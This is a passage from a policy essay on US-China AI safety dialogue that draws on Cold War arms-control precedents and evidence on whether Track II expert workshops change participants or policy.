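Haas expected experts to matter most when politicians are unsure what they want, which may describe Beijing. In September 2025, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, asked people involved in China's AI safety framework about misuse and loss of control. They told him these risks were on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about them, as he recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

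In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that the two governments should pursue "AI safety in parallel". Each would test its own models for its own reasons and share some of its methods, without making its safety work depend on concessions from the other. He thinks Americans would benefit because Chinese companies, which already have heavy obligations to their regulators, do much less voluntary testing for extreme risks than American ones.

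### Pugwash and the sealed boxes

People often cite the Pugwash conferences as proof that technical talk can reach a hostile government. The conferences began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet and discuss nuclear weapons. Emanuel Adler, writing in the same journal issue as Haas, argued that American experts worked out the main ideas of arms control around 1960 and that those ideas reached Moscow partly through Pugwash.

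Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that the Soviet system gave outsiders few ways to reach the leadership, but that a scientist who did reach it could change policy quickly. In 1986, for instance, Mikhail Gorbachev refused to cut nuclear missiles unless President Reagan limited his planned missile defences. Soviet physicists, some of them in regular contact with Americans, argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat such defences. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles, and the two countries signed a treaty on them that December. He had other reasons to want a treaty, including a weak economy, so the physicists probably made it easier for him to do something he was already considering.

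An earlier case shows how far a technical idea can get before it meets political obstacles. By 1962 the talks on banning nuclear tests had stalled over inspections. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet scientists discussed sealed automatic stations that could record earthquakes and explosions without foreign staff. In December Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil, with two or three inspections a year.

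The Americans wanted eight to ten inspections, and later seven. Khrushchev thought they had gone back on their word, because a Soviet diplomat had reported that an American ambassador said two to four would be enough. The ambassador denied saying this. As with the monitoring posts in 1958, nobody could work out the right number from seismology alone, and the treaty of 1963 did not cover underground tests. The scientists had solved the part they could in about three months, but they may also have encouraged Khrushchev to think that the rest was nearly settled.

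### Politics inside the measurements

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book on the scientists who advise American regulators, Sheila Jasanoff showed that people fight over where science ends and policy begins because the answer determines who makes the decision. Anyone who gets a question classed as scientific takes it away from politicians and the public. She and two colleagues had earlier compared how the United States, Britain, France and West Germany regulated chemicals. Officials in different countries often had much the same studies and still disagreed about whether a substance was dangerous enough to restrict.

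Even a standard method can contain a political choice. In 1995 economists working for the UN's climate panel estimated the cost of the deaths that climate change would cause. They valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and one in the poorest countries at a tenth of that, because they based the figures on what people would pay to reduce a risk, and poor people can pay less. Delegates from developing countries were outraged, and the summary that governments approved did not endorse the figures. The economists had followed normal practice in their field, which is probably why they didn't expect the objections.

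AI tests involve similar choices. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous and two delegations have to choose a pass mark. A strict mark stops nine of the dangerous models but also 27 harmless ones. A looser mark stops six dangerous models and nine harmless ones. The strict mark therefore stops three more dangerous models and 18 more harmless ones, or six harmless models for each dangerous one. No experiment can show whether to accept that trade-off. A government that fears terrorists might accept it readily, while one whose companies made most of the harmless models might not.

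The choice of which models to test can also be political even when it looks like a matter of convenience. Outsiders can most easily test models whose files anyone can download. Almost all Chinese models are open in this way, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), whereas the strongest American ones are mostly closed. A joint team that chose models for ease of testing would publish a mostly Chinese list of dangerous models, even if nobody on the team intended that.

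Some arguments for technical talks are political. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value safety talks for what Washington can learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese scientist who read that before a session on test methods would have good reason to say less.

### Geneva, May 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI risks on 14 May 2024. The usual American account is that the delegations were mismatched. Singer, who works with Sheehan at Carnegie, writes that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted to lift export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander also call it a mismatch and say the talks drifted into politics and trade. They add that the meeting focused on military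 uses of AI, which neither government mentioned in its summary.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists six bodies in the Chinese delegation, and only two of them handle foreign policy. The other four, which write much of China's AI policy, were the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator. The statement doesn't name the people they sent, who may have been administrators rather than engineers.

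The American delegation wasn't purely technical either. It included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter that translated the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, names the chairs as Yang Tao, the ministry's head of North American affairs, and two Americans, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. Center trained as a historian and Chhabra as a lawyer, and Chhabra had helped design the chip controls the Chinese wanted to discuss.

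Chinese accounts don't describe a mismatch. *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, describes the exchange as "in-depth, professional and constructive". China called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American "restrictions and repression", while the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. In *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), Zhu Rongsheng of CISS said that the new channel could reduce misjudgments but that American containment made the dialogue harder. Six days before the meeting, members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill to restrict exports of AI systems themselves.

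The planned agenda may explain the Chinese complaints about chips better than the guest list does. American officials had said beforehand that the two sides would discuss how each defined "risk" and "safety" (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*). If China's government believes that being cut off from advanced chips is a risk, its diplomats were keeping to the agenda when they raised it, though the Americans heard a change of subject.

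Two former White House officials also point to a difference in purpose. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China under President Biden, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the idea of AI talks "the cold shoulder", partly because of the export controls. Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic" on his Brookings podcast and blamed poor preparation, which left each side with its own idea of the agenda.

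Nobody has published a record of the session, so the accounts can't be checked against what people said. The evidence that the two sides had different purposes is stronger than the evidence that they had different expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal that each side pair senior officials with technical experts seems sensible, but it might not resolve a difference in purpose. If Beijing had sent six computer scientists to Geneva, they might have had an excellent discussion of test methods while their government still wondered what it gained from the talks.

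The November agreement that followed, on human control of nuclear weapons, was hardly technical. MacCarthy and Schonander note that each side already wanted such control for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

### One test result and four ideas of safety

Suppose a joint team tests a Chinese model that anyone can download. Both delegations accept that it gives real help to someone attacking a power station and that a competent user can remove its safeguards in an afternoon.

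An American who works on extreme risks concludes that the company should not have published the model. Singer wants official talks to stick to extreme risks, which neither government can contain alone.

A Chinese diplomat agrees about the power station but replies that clinics in poor countries use the same model because it costs them almost nothing, and that without open models those countries would depend on a few American companies. He is thinking of safety as part of development. The two governments' slogans in Geneva reflected a similar difference. Project Syndicate notes that the Americans wanted AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", while the Chinese wanted it "beneficial, safe, and fair".

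A third participant thinks the result is about chips. If she is American, she may say it proves China should not have the chips to train the next model. The Straits Times reports that Scott Bessent called American labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If she is Chinese, she may say her colleagues could have tested the model more thoroughly with more computers. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider looser export controls in exchange for a safety pact. Singer rejects any trade of chips for safety.

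The last participant defends open models because anyone can examine them and repair their faults. He could be American or Chinese. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as a hidden attempt to hold China back.

All four accept the test result but still disagree about what follows from it. They also disagree about what counts as a safety measure. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in software. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first, and the group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive also turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Americans could reasonably call this caution, but a Chinese hospital running the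 same software would have the same flaws without the same help in finding them.

MacCarthy and Schonander think access is too contentious for American politicians and should stay off the agenda. They are probably right about the politicians, but a dialogue that excludes access leaves out a danger that Chinese experts could describe in purely technical terms.

### Where the two cases part

Defenders and critics of technical talk agree that it can produce sound findings, but they expect different things to happen when a finding hurts one side's interests. If technical talk keeps politics out, experts should stand by a method even after it has embarrassed their own country, and their disagreements should not follow nationality. If it only hides the politics, experts should agree until a finding threatens their country's interests, then find faults in a method they had accepted. The American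 and Soviet seismologists came close to the second pattern after 1958, with Hans Bethe as an exception.

The treaty to protect the ozone layer gives some support to both views. Haas used it as an example of expert influence, and governments did act in 1987 on what atmospheric scientists had told them. But India and China stayed out, objecting mainly to the cost, because rich countries had made most of the harmful chemicals and poor ones would have to buy the substitutes. In 1990 the rich countries promised a fund of $160 million, to rise to $240 million if India and China joined. Both joined within about two years, but only after diplomats had bargained openly over who would pay.

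For AI, the best evidence would be a joint finding against a leading American or Chinese model shortly before its release. Observers could then see whether that country's experts still defended the test six months later, and whether the other government used the finding to justify new trade restrictions. Nothing like this seems to have happened yet. In November 2026, Bessent reported an agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions, but it doesn't require either army to give up anything it admits to doing. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement appears in no written statement.

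The two cases also differ in who gains from waiting. Leaving a question off the agenda usually preserves the status quo. If the experts never discuss chip controls or open models, the controls remain and Chinese companies keep publishing the models. MacCarthy and Schonander's exclusions are therefore partly balanced, though leaving out access to American models suits only Washington. Rouhana and Korper made a similar complaint about dialogue that improves relations without changing the distribution of power.

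It may not be possible to keep the subjects apart for long. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from Singapore, argued a week after Geneva that nobody can fully separate AI from the rest of the relationship. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent now leads on relations with China and set up the official AI dialogue, which he said would involve sharing testing methods. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department also helped write the tighter chip rule that Washington issued three days before the Shenzhen summit. Chinese experts will almost certainly connect that rule with the dialogue.

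### Ways to keep the politics in view

The Antarctic Treaty is a good precedent for working together on science without pretending that a dispute has gone away. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlap. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the treaty in 1959. It provides that nothing anyone does there while it is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, so geologists can put up a hut without helping their government claim territory.

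Britain and Argentina adopted a similar formula for the Falkland Islands in 1989 and set up a joint fisheries commission a year later. The commission stopped meeting in 2005 as the sovereignty dispute grew worse, and did not meet again for more than a decade. A written reservation can protect technical work while a dispute is quiet, but perhaps not when it is getting worse.

Unofficial experts can't bind their governments, but they could put a disclaimer at the top of each joint finding, such as "Taking part in this test implies no view on export controls." This partly answers Chinese participants' fear that Washington will cite their agreement to justify the next restriction. An American who thinks the finding does support a restriction should refuse any stronger disclaimer, and the group would then know that its members disagree on that point.

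A list of the questions the talks have set aside would do more. The co-chairs would keep it to one page, bring it to every meeting and let either side add a question without the other's consent. The list below is an invented example, and nobody seems to have tried one in this form.

| Question set aside | Why it matters to the technical work | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| American limits on chip sales | Testing large models takes many chips | One side can't run an agreed test because it lacks computers |
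| Whether companies should publish model files | Users can remove a published model's safeguards | A published model fails a test that both sides accept |
| Chinese access to American models that find software flaws | Hospitals in both countries use some of the same software | Testers find a flaw that affects both countries |
| What poorer countries would lose | A strict pass mark may remove the models they can afford | The group is about to recommend a pass mark |

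The last column is the most important because it records when the group has agreed, in advance and while nobody is angry, that it must return to the politics. Without it, a list of postponed questions becomes a way to avoid them. Burton's first group also set aside its hardest question and came back to it, but without a plan.

The facilitator could spend ten minutes on the list at the start of a meeting, allowing additions but no speeches, and half an hour at the end asking whether anything the group has learned affects the list. Some participants will probably use the ten minutes to recite official complaints. It would help to limit each question to one sentence and to ask each side to put the other's concern into words, as in Kelman's session on needs and fears.

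She can also have the group record the choices that went into a technical result. In the earlier example, the experts would note beside the pass mark that the strict option stops 18 more harmless models, and they would record whose models those are likely to be and which members preferred the looser option. Engineers may find this tedious. But an official who reads the finding later would see that governments still have a choice to make, and neither side could claim that the science had already settled it.

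## Do these workshops work, and how would anyone know?

Officials may never read a workshop's findings, but the people who wrote them may still have learned a good deal from one another. A government can also take up an idea from a workshop that changed nobody's mind. It therefore makes sense to ask separately whether participants change, whether the change lasts and whether policy changes because of the workshop. Researchers have tested the first two on students and members of the public, but hardly ever on senior experts. Most claims about policy come from people who ran or attended the workshops.

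### Do participants change?

Most of the evidence is about contact between unfriendly groups in general. The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact would reduce prejudice if the groups met as equals, worked together towards a common goal and had the support of the authorities. *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies with more than 250,000 participants. Contact typically reduced prejudice, even without Allport's conditions, and the average reduction was 0.43 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who had contact would be less prejudiced than a random person who hadn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if contact had no effect.

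But 71% of these studies were surveys, and people who dislike a group tend to avoid it, so a survey can make contact look more useful than it is. Only 5% were experiments. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck and colleagues, 2019) found 27 studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. Their average effect was 0.39. In three of them, the researchers had published their analysis plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out the most flattering result. The average effect in those three was only 0.016.

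Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, applied a similar safeguard by using only experiments that researchers had registered in advance and counting only the outcomes they had named beforehand as the main ones.

| Review | Evidence | Average effect, in standard deviations | Chance that a random person with contact is less prejudiced than one without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 | 62% |
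| Paluck and colleagues | 27 experiments | 0.39 | 61% |
| Lowe | 41 registered experiments, 39,623 people | 0.08 | 52% |

When contact was combined with something else, such as training, Lowe's average rose to 0.13. A workshop is closer to this kind of programme, and it might do more because it lasts for days, whereas half of Lowe's experiments involved an hour of contact or less. But longer contact doesn't guarantee a larger effect. In northern Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren gave Christian and Muslim men 16 weeks of computer classes, some mixed and some not, and found no change in prejudice. In Lebanon, young Lebanese and Syrians who spent 12 weeks in mixed classes learned more about resolving conflicts than those in separate classes, but were less willing to attend an event celebrating the other group's culture.

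These results don't carry over easily to senior experts. Paluck and colleagues found no experiments on interracial contact among people over 25. Lowe's experiments include older people, but they cover groups such as castes, refugees and police officers, not advisers from rival states. They also measure prejudice and relations between groups, which may not be what matters in talks on AI. An American engineer can like her Chinese colleagues from the start and still not know which inspections they could accept.

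One of Lowe's results may matter more for such talks. Contact changed people's attitudes and behaviour towards the individuals they had met more than towards the whole group. An American might therefore come to trust the Tsinghua professor across the table without trusting the Chinese government any more. Herbert Kelman would probably have been content with that, since he wanted no more than an "uneasy coalition".

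An ordinary experiment on an expert dialogue would also be too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 by the usual statistical standard, researchers need about 85 people who attended and 85 who didn't. For an effect of 0.08, they need about 2,450 in each group. With 24 in each group, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 or more, nearly twice the largest average in the table.

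### Does the change last?

The most encouraging study comes from Sri Lanka. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) compared young people who had attended a four-day workshop with two groups who had not. Schools had nominated the people in one of these groups, but they never attended, which makes it less likely that the workshop had simply attracted kinder people. A year later, the participants still showed more empathy towards the other ethnic group. They also gave more money to help its poor children, which is better evidence than questionnaire answers because they had to give something up.

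This change may have lasted because participants spent four days away from everyday life, whereas the effect of Bruneau and Saxe's 15-minute exchange was gone within a week. But the two studies also differed in their participants, their conflicts and what they measured.

The Sri Lankan government signed a ceasefire in 2002 with the Tamil Tigers, the separatist movement it had been fighting. Full-scale war resumed in 2006 and ended with the government's military victory in 2009. Nobody could expect one workshop to prevent that, but the return to war shows why a workshop's lasting effect on empathy has to be judged separately from its effect on the conflict. A later report by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which drew on a randomised experiment in Sri Lanka, concluded that reconciliation work may do little to prevent mass atrocities in the short run, although it may reduce the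 risk over a longer period.

Workshops can change attitudes for months even if the two sides never meet. In one experiment, 508 Israelis attended one of three kinds of five-hour workshop, none with Palestinians present. Those who learned that groups of people can change were more hopeful and more willing to make concessions than those who learned to cope with stress, and the difference lasted through six months of frequent violence.

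Outside events can also overwhelm a workshop's effects. Rouhana describes a study by David Bargal and Haviva Bar that compared Arab and Jewish pupils in Israel who had attended workshops to pupils who had not, in each year from 1984 to 1988. Attitudes improved in some years and worsened in others. Bargal and Bar concluded that political events probably influenced the changes more than the workshops did. They also thought their questionnaires had missed some of the change, and recommended interviews and similar methods. They may be right, but researchers can say this after any disappointing result.

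If Washington tightens its chip rules a week after American and Chinese experts meet to discuss AI risk, a later survey of the Chinese participants would reflect their reaction to the rules as well as anything they had learned at the meeting. A single survey can't separate the two.

### Did the workshops change policy?

Kelman's claim about the Oslo agreement is the best known. In October 1993, three weeks after Yitzhak Rabin and Yasser Arafat shook hands in Washington, he told the Harvard student newspaper that his workshops had developed "the sense of possibility". By then he had held about three dozen meetings. Hackney's *Prof. Assists Mideast Peace* also quotes a Harvard historian of religion who said nobody who knew Kelman would be surprised if he had a hand in a solution. The quote is praise from a colleague and includes no example of an idea that reached a negotiator.

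Two years later Kelman claimed, more specifically, that the workshops had prepared people to negotiate, produced information and ideas that went into the negotiations, and helped create a political atmosphere in which the two sides were open to a new relationship. Rouhana, who ran the continuing workshop with him, found no clear empirical evidence for any of these claims.

The claim that the workshops prepared people for the Oslo talks is the easiest to check, because a researcher could count how many of the negotiators had attended one. But Kelman had invited people who were likely to matter, so some of them would have become negotiators anyway. Checking the claim about ideas would require dated papers showing that an idea came up in a workshop before it came up in the talks. The claim about atmosphere is the hardest to check, because European institutions and others had organised hundreds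 of Israeli-Palestinian meetings that could also have changed it.

Rouhana thinks this "dialogue industry" may have made it politically easier for the Israeli government to negotiate openly with the PLO. But he also gives strong reasons why the government would have wanted to negotiate anyway. Israel faced a continuing confrontation with the Palestinians, the Gulf War had weakened the PLO, and the Soviet Union had collapsed.

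Ronald Fisher's *Paving the Way* (2005) presents the nine cases he considered the strongest available evidence that unofficial work had influenced official peacemaking, from Burton's talks on Indonesia and Malaysia to the peace between Peru and Ecuador. Because Fisher chose them for their success, they can show how ideas reach officials but not how often. Çuhadar and Dayton's 79 unofficial projects came from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict alone, so nine successes from around the world may be a small share of all attempts. Some chapters are also by people who ran the workshops, including Kelman.

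The workshops on Peru and Ecuador show how hard it is to tell whether workshops work. The two countries fought a short war over their border in early 1995 and made peace in October 1998. Edy Kaufman and Saúl Sosnowski of the University of Maryland, who wrote the chapter about the workshops, started bringing together influential people from both countries in 1997. By then Argentina, Brazil, Chile and the United States, the guarantors of a 1942 border treaty, had been mediating for two years. The two presidents eventually asked these four countries to decide the remaining dispute, and both parliaments agreed beforehand to accept the result.

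The guarantors could offer a binding decision, which no workshop could. The workshop participants may have helped make the decision acceptable at home, especially in Ecuador, which gave up its claim to most of the disputed land. Newspaper articles by participants, or polls taken before and after they spoke publicly, would be some evidence that they did. That peace followed the workshops is very weak evidence, because official talks were already under way.

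Moldova fought its breakaway region of Transnistria in 1992, and outside academics ran workshops between 1993 and 2000, described in a chapter subtitled "Problems and Possibilities". A quarter of a century later, the two sides still had no settlement, but they hadn't gone back to war either. The workshops may have helped keep the peace, but Russian troops also stayed in the region and both sides had much to lose, so this one case can't show whether the workshops made a difference.

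Fisher's book also covers the meetings in England from 1987 to 1990 between prominent Afrikaners and the African National Congress (ANC), which was then illegal in South Africa. The evidence is better for these meetings because a historian can trace the contact from one named person to the next. One of the Afrikaners, the philosopher Willie Esterhuyse, reported to the government's intelligence service and told the ANC's Thabo Mbeki that he was doing so. In September 1989 the service used this connection to arrange its own secret meeting with Mbeki in Switzerland. Officials had already been talking to Nelson Mandela in prison, so negotiations would probably have started anyway, but the unofficial meetings clearly gave the government a way to reach the ANC's leaders abroad.

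### Rouhana's critique

Rouhana thinks practitioners make their work nearly impossible to evaluate. Burton had a definite goal, a solution that participants could take to their leaders. But Rouhana says most others state only that they want to help resolve the conflict, without explaining what should change or how. They also describe their methods too loosely for anyone else to repeat them.

Rouhana also distrusts practitioners as judges of their own work, because they have built careers on it and have to justify the money spent. Many also see a conflict mainly through the workshop, so when participants learn to trust each other over three days, practitioners may report that the two nations now trust each other more. Participants are less likely to make this mistake because they go home to the conflict, but they may exaggerate the benefits to justify their time and effort. Rouhana's example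 is Louise Diamond, an American who ran workshops in Cyprus and wrote that exploring the needs behind positions "almost inevitably" changes people's hearts and minds. He says this claim should be tested.

Rouhana instead lists ways in which workshops could plausibly help. Participants can try out an idea on the other side before a government risks it. Meetings can get the public used to contact with an enemy, as Israeli politicians' meetings with a PLO member may have done. Ideas that look hopeless now can also be kept until the balance of power changes. This last benefit is hard to evaluate, because the organizers of a workshop that achieves nothing for twenty years can always claim that its ideas are still waiting. Rouhana concedes that these ideas may come to nothing.

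Harold Saunders doubts that social science can judge these workshops. He thinks tracing how an idea comes to matter may be a job for historians, but historians need documents, and confidential workshops leave very few.

### Ways to evaluate a workshop

Rouhana proposes testing parts of the method in experiments. Separate groups could each spend three hours on a different activity, such as presenting each side's needs, sensitivity training, discussing forgiveness or learning to negotiate. Researchers could then compare how well each group understands the conflict and whether it can reach an agreement. He suggests using students, since real participants may resent being research subjects and any record threatens confidentiality. The results would show which activity teaches students most, but real participants, such as retired generals, might respond differently.

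In 2001 Tamra Pearson d'Estrée and three colleagues offered a broader framework. They divided possible results into four groups:

- changes in how participants think, such as new knowledge or a new way of describing the problem
- changes in relations, such as more empathy
- foundations for transfer, such as a joint document or participants with access to leaders
- foundations for a settlement, such as new networks or ideas that enter official debate

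They also distinguished between results during the workshop, soon after it and in the long run, and between effects on individuals, communities and whole societies. An evaluator using this framework would not call a workshop a failure just because there was no treaty six months later, or a success just because the participants exchanged telephone numbers. The framework lists where to look for effects, but it can't show that the workshop caused them.

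Jay Rothman's "action evaluation" deals more directly with vague goals. At the start, organisers, participants and funders each write down what they hope to achieve and why. They then agree on shared goals and return to them as the work goes on. This would have been useful in Belfast, where critics complained that the organisers' goals contradicted each other. But people can revise their goals to match what happened, so an evaluator should keep the first version.

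### Did unofficial talks put AI on the presidents' agenda?

In May 2024 an unnamed participant in the unofficial talks on military AI made a claim much like Kelman's. He told DefenseScoop that without Track II dialogues, AI probably would not have been among the seven outcomes of the November 2023 summit between Presidents Biden and Xi. He argued that because AI is so complicated, officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders.

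The timing fits, because these talks took up AI around 2018 and the Brookings-CISS dialogue began in 2019. Ideas could also have spread, at least on the American side, because former officials told old colleagues about the meetings, sometimes over a beer. The participant could only hope that the Chinese did the same. Brookings says its team worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. That shows what the organisers intended, but not that any official acted on it.

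The governments had many other reasons to discuss AI in 2023. ChatGPT had come out in late 2022. In October 2023, Xi announced a Chinese plan for governing AI worldwide and Biden signed his executive order on AI. Two weeks before the summit, both countries joined an international declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. According to Julian Gewirtz, Beijing was at first unenthusiastic about official AI talks, so either the experts hadn't persuaded it or the American government had to do much of the persuading.

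The participant hedged his claim, and he may be right. But he also had a motive to believe it, since he and Jack Shanahan had both been criticized for taking part. No official from either government seems to have confirmed it publicly. A memo that recommended AI as a summit topic and cited the unofficial talks would settle the matter, if one exists.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

Andrew Forrest's claim that the Brookings-CISS glossary led to the November 2024 statement doesn't fit the dates, but a weaker claim about the dialogue does. Months before Biden and Xi announced their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, Brookings had reported that the two teams agreed on it, so the experts didn't claim the idea after the fact.

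Only China's agreement to the statement was new, though. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, China had its own reasons for agreeing. The similar wording used by the experts and the presidents doesn't show that the presidents got the idea from the experts, because "human control" was also in the 2022 promise.

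The experts may still have helped in a smaller way, such as by assuring Beijing that the proposal wasn't a trap. The Chinese participants would know best. If one of them wrote a report in 2023 saying that the Americans were sincere, and a ministry used it to prepare for the summit, the evidence that the dialogue had an effect would be stronger than Kelman's evidence that his workshops contributed to Oslo.

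### What a dialogue could record

A dialogue could collect better evidence from its first meeting. Nobody seems to have tried the plan below.

| What to record | When | What would count against the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's guesses about the other side's views | Before the meeting, after it and six months later | The guesses improve no more on subjects the group discussed than on others |
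| Every serious idea, with its date and full text | Last day | Governments ignore them all, or had already published them |
| Which offices participants briefed, and how officials reacted | Three months later | Participants briefed nobody |
| Officials' own accounts of where a policy came from | A year after the policy, by an outside interviewer | They name other sources and never mention the talks |
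| Leaks, lost jobs and refusals to return | Every meeting | Participants suffer for having attended |

The first measure avoids the problem of small numbers. The co-chairs would choose ten subjects and draw lots to decide which five the group will discuss. Before and after the meeting, participants would anonymously answer a question on each subject, such as whether they would accept testers from a third country, and guess how many of the twelve people on the other side would say yes. Suppose the guesses are wrong by four people on average before the meeting, and afterwards by two on the subjects the group discussed and 3.5 on the others. Guesses improved by 0.5 even without discussion, so the discussion probably accounts for about 1.5 of the improvement of two on the subjects the group discussed.

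The five undiscussed subjects serve as the comparison, so the organisers would not need a group of experts who stayed at home. News from outside would affect both sets of subjects. With ten questions the gap between the sets could easily be luck, so the organisers would have to repeat the exercise over several meetings. Participants may also discuss the other five subjects at dinner, which would make the workshop's effect look smaller than it is. Asking the same questions six months later would show how much people had forgotten.

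Recording ideas brings a different risk, because organisers who count how many ideas governments adopt may start to favour safe ones that officials were about to adopt anyway. To discourage this, each participant could estimate how likely governments are to adopt each idea within two years if the group does nothing. Adoption of an idea rated at 10% would then be much better evidence of the group's influence than adoption of one rated at 90%. The ratings are only opinions, and a group that wanted to look influential could set them low, so the outside evaluator should collect some from experts who have no connection with the dialogue.

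All this creates a written record, which Kelman avoided and which could get a Chinese professor or a former American official into trouble. The guesses can stay anonymous, and the file of ideas needs no names. A university in a third country could hold the file and open it after ten years, or sooner if both co-chairs agree. If one delegation refuses to keep even that record, the group can still publish its ideas with a date, as Brookings did in 2024.
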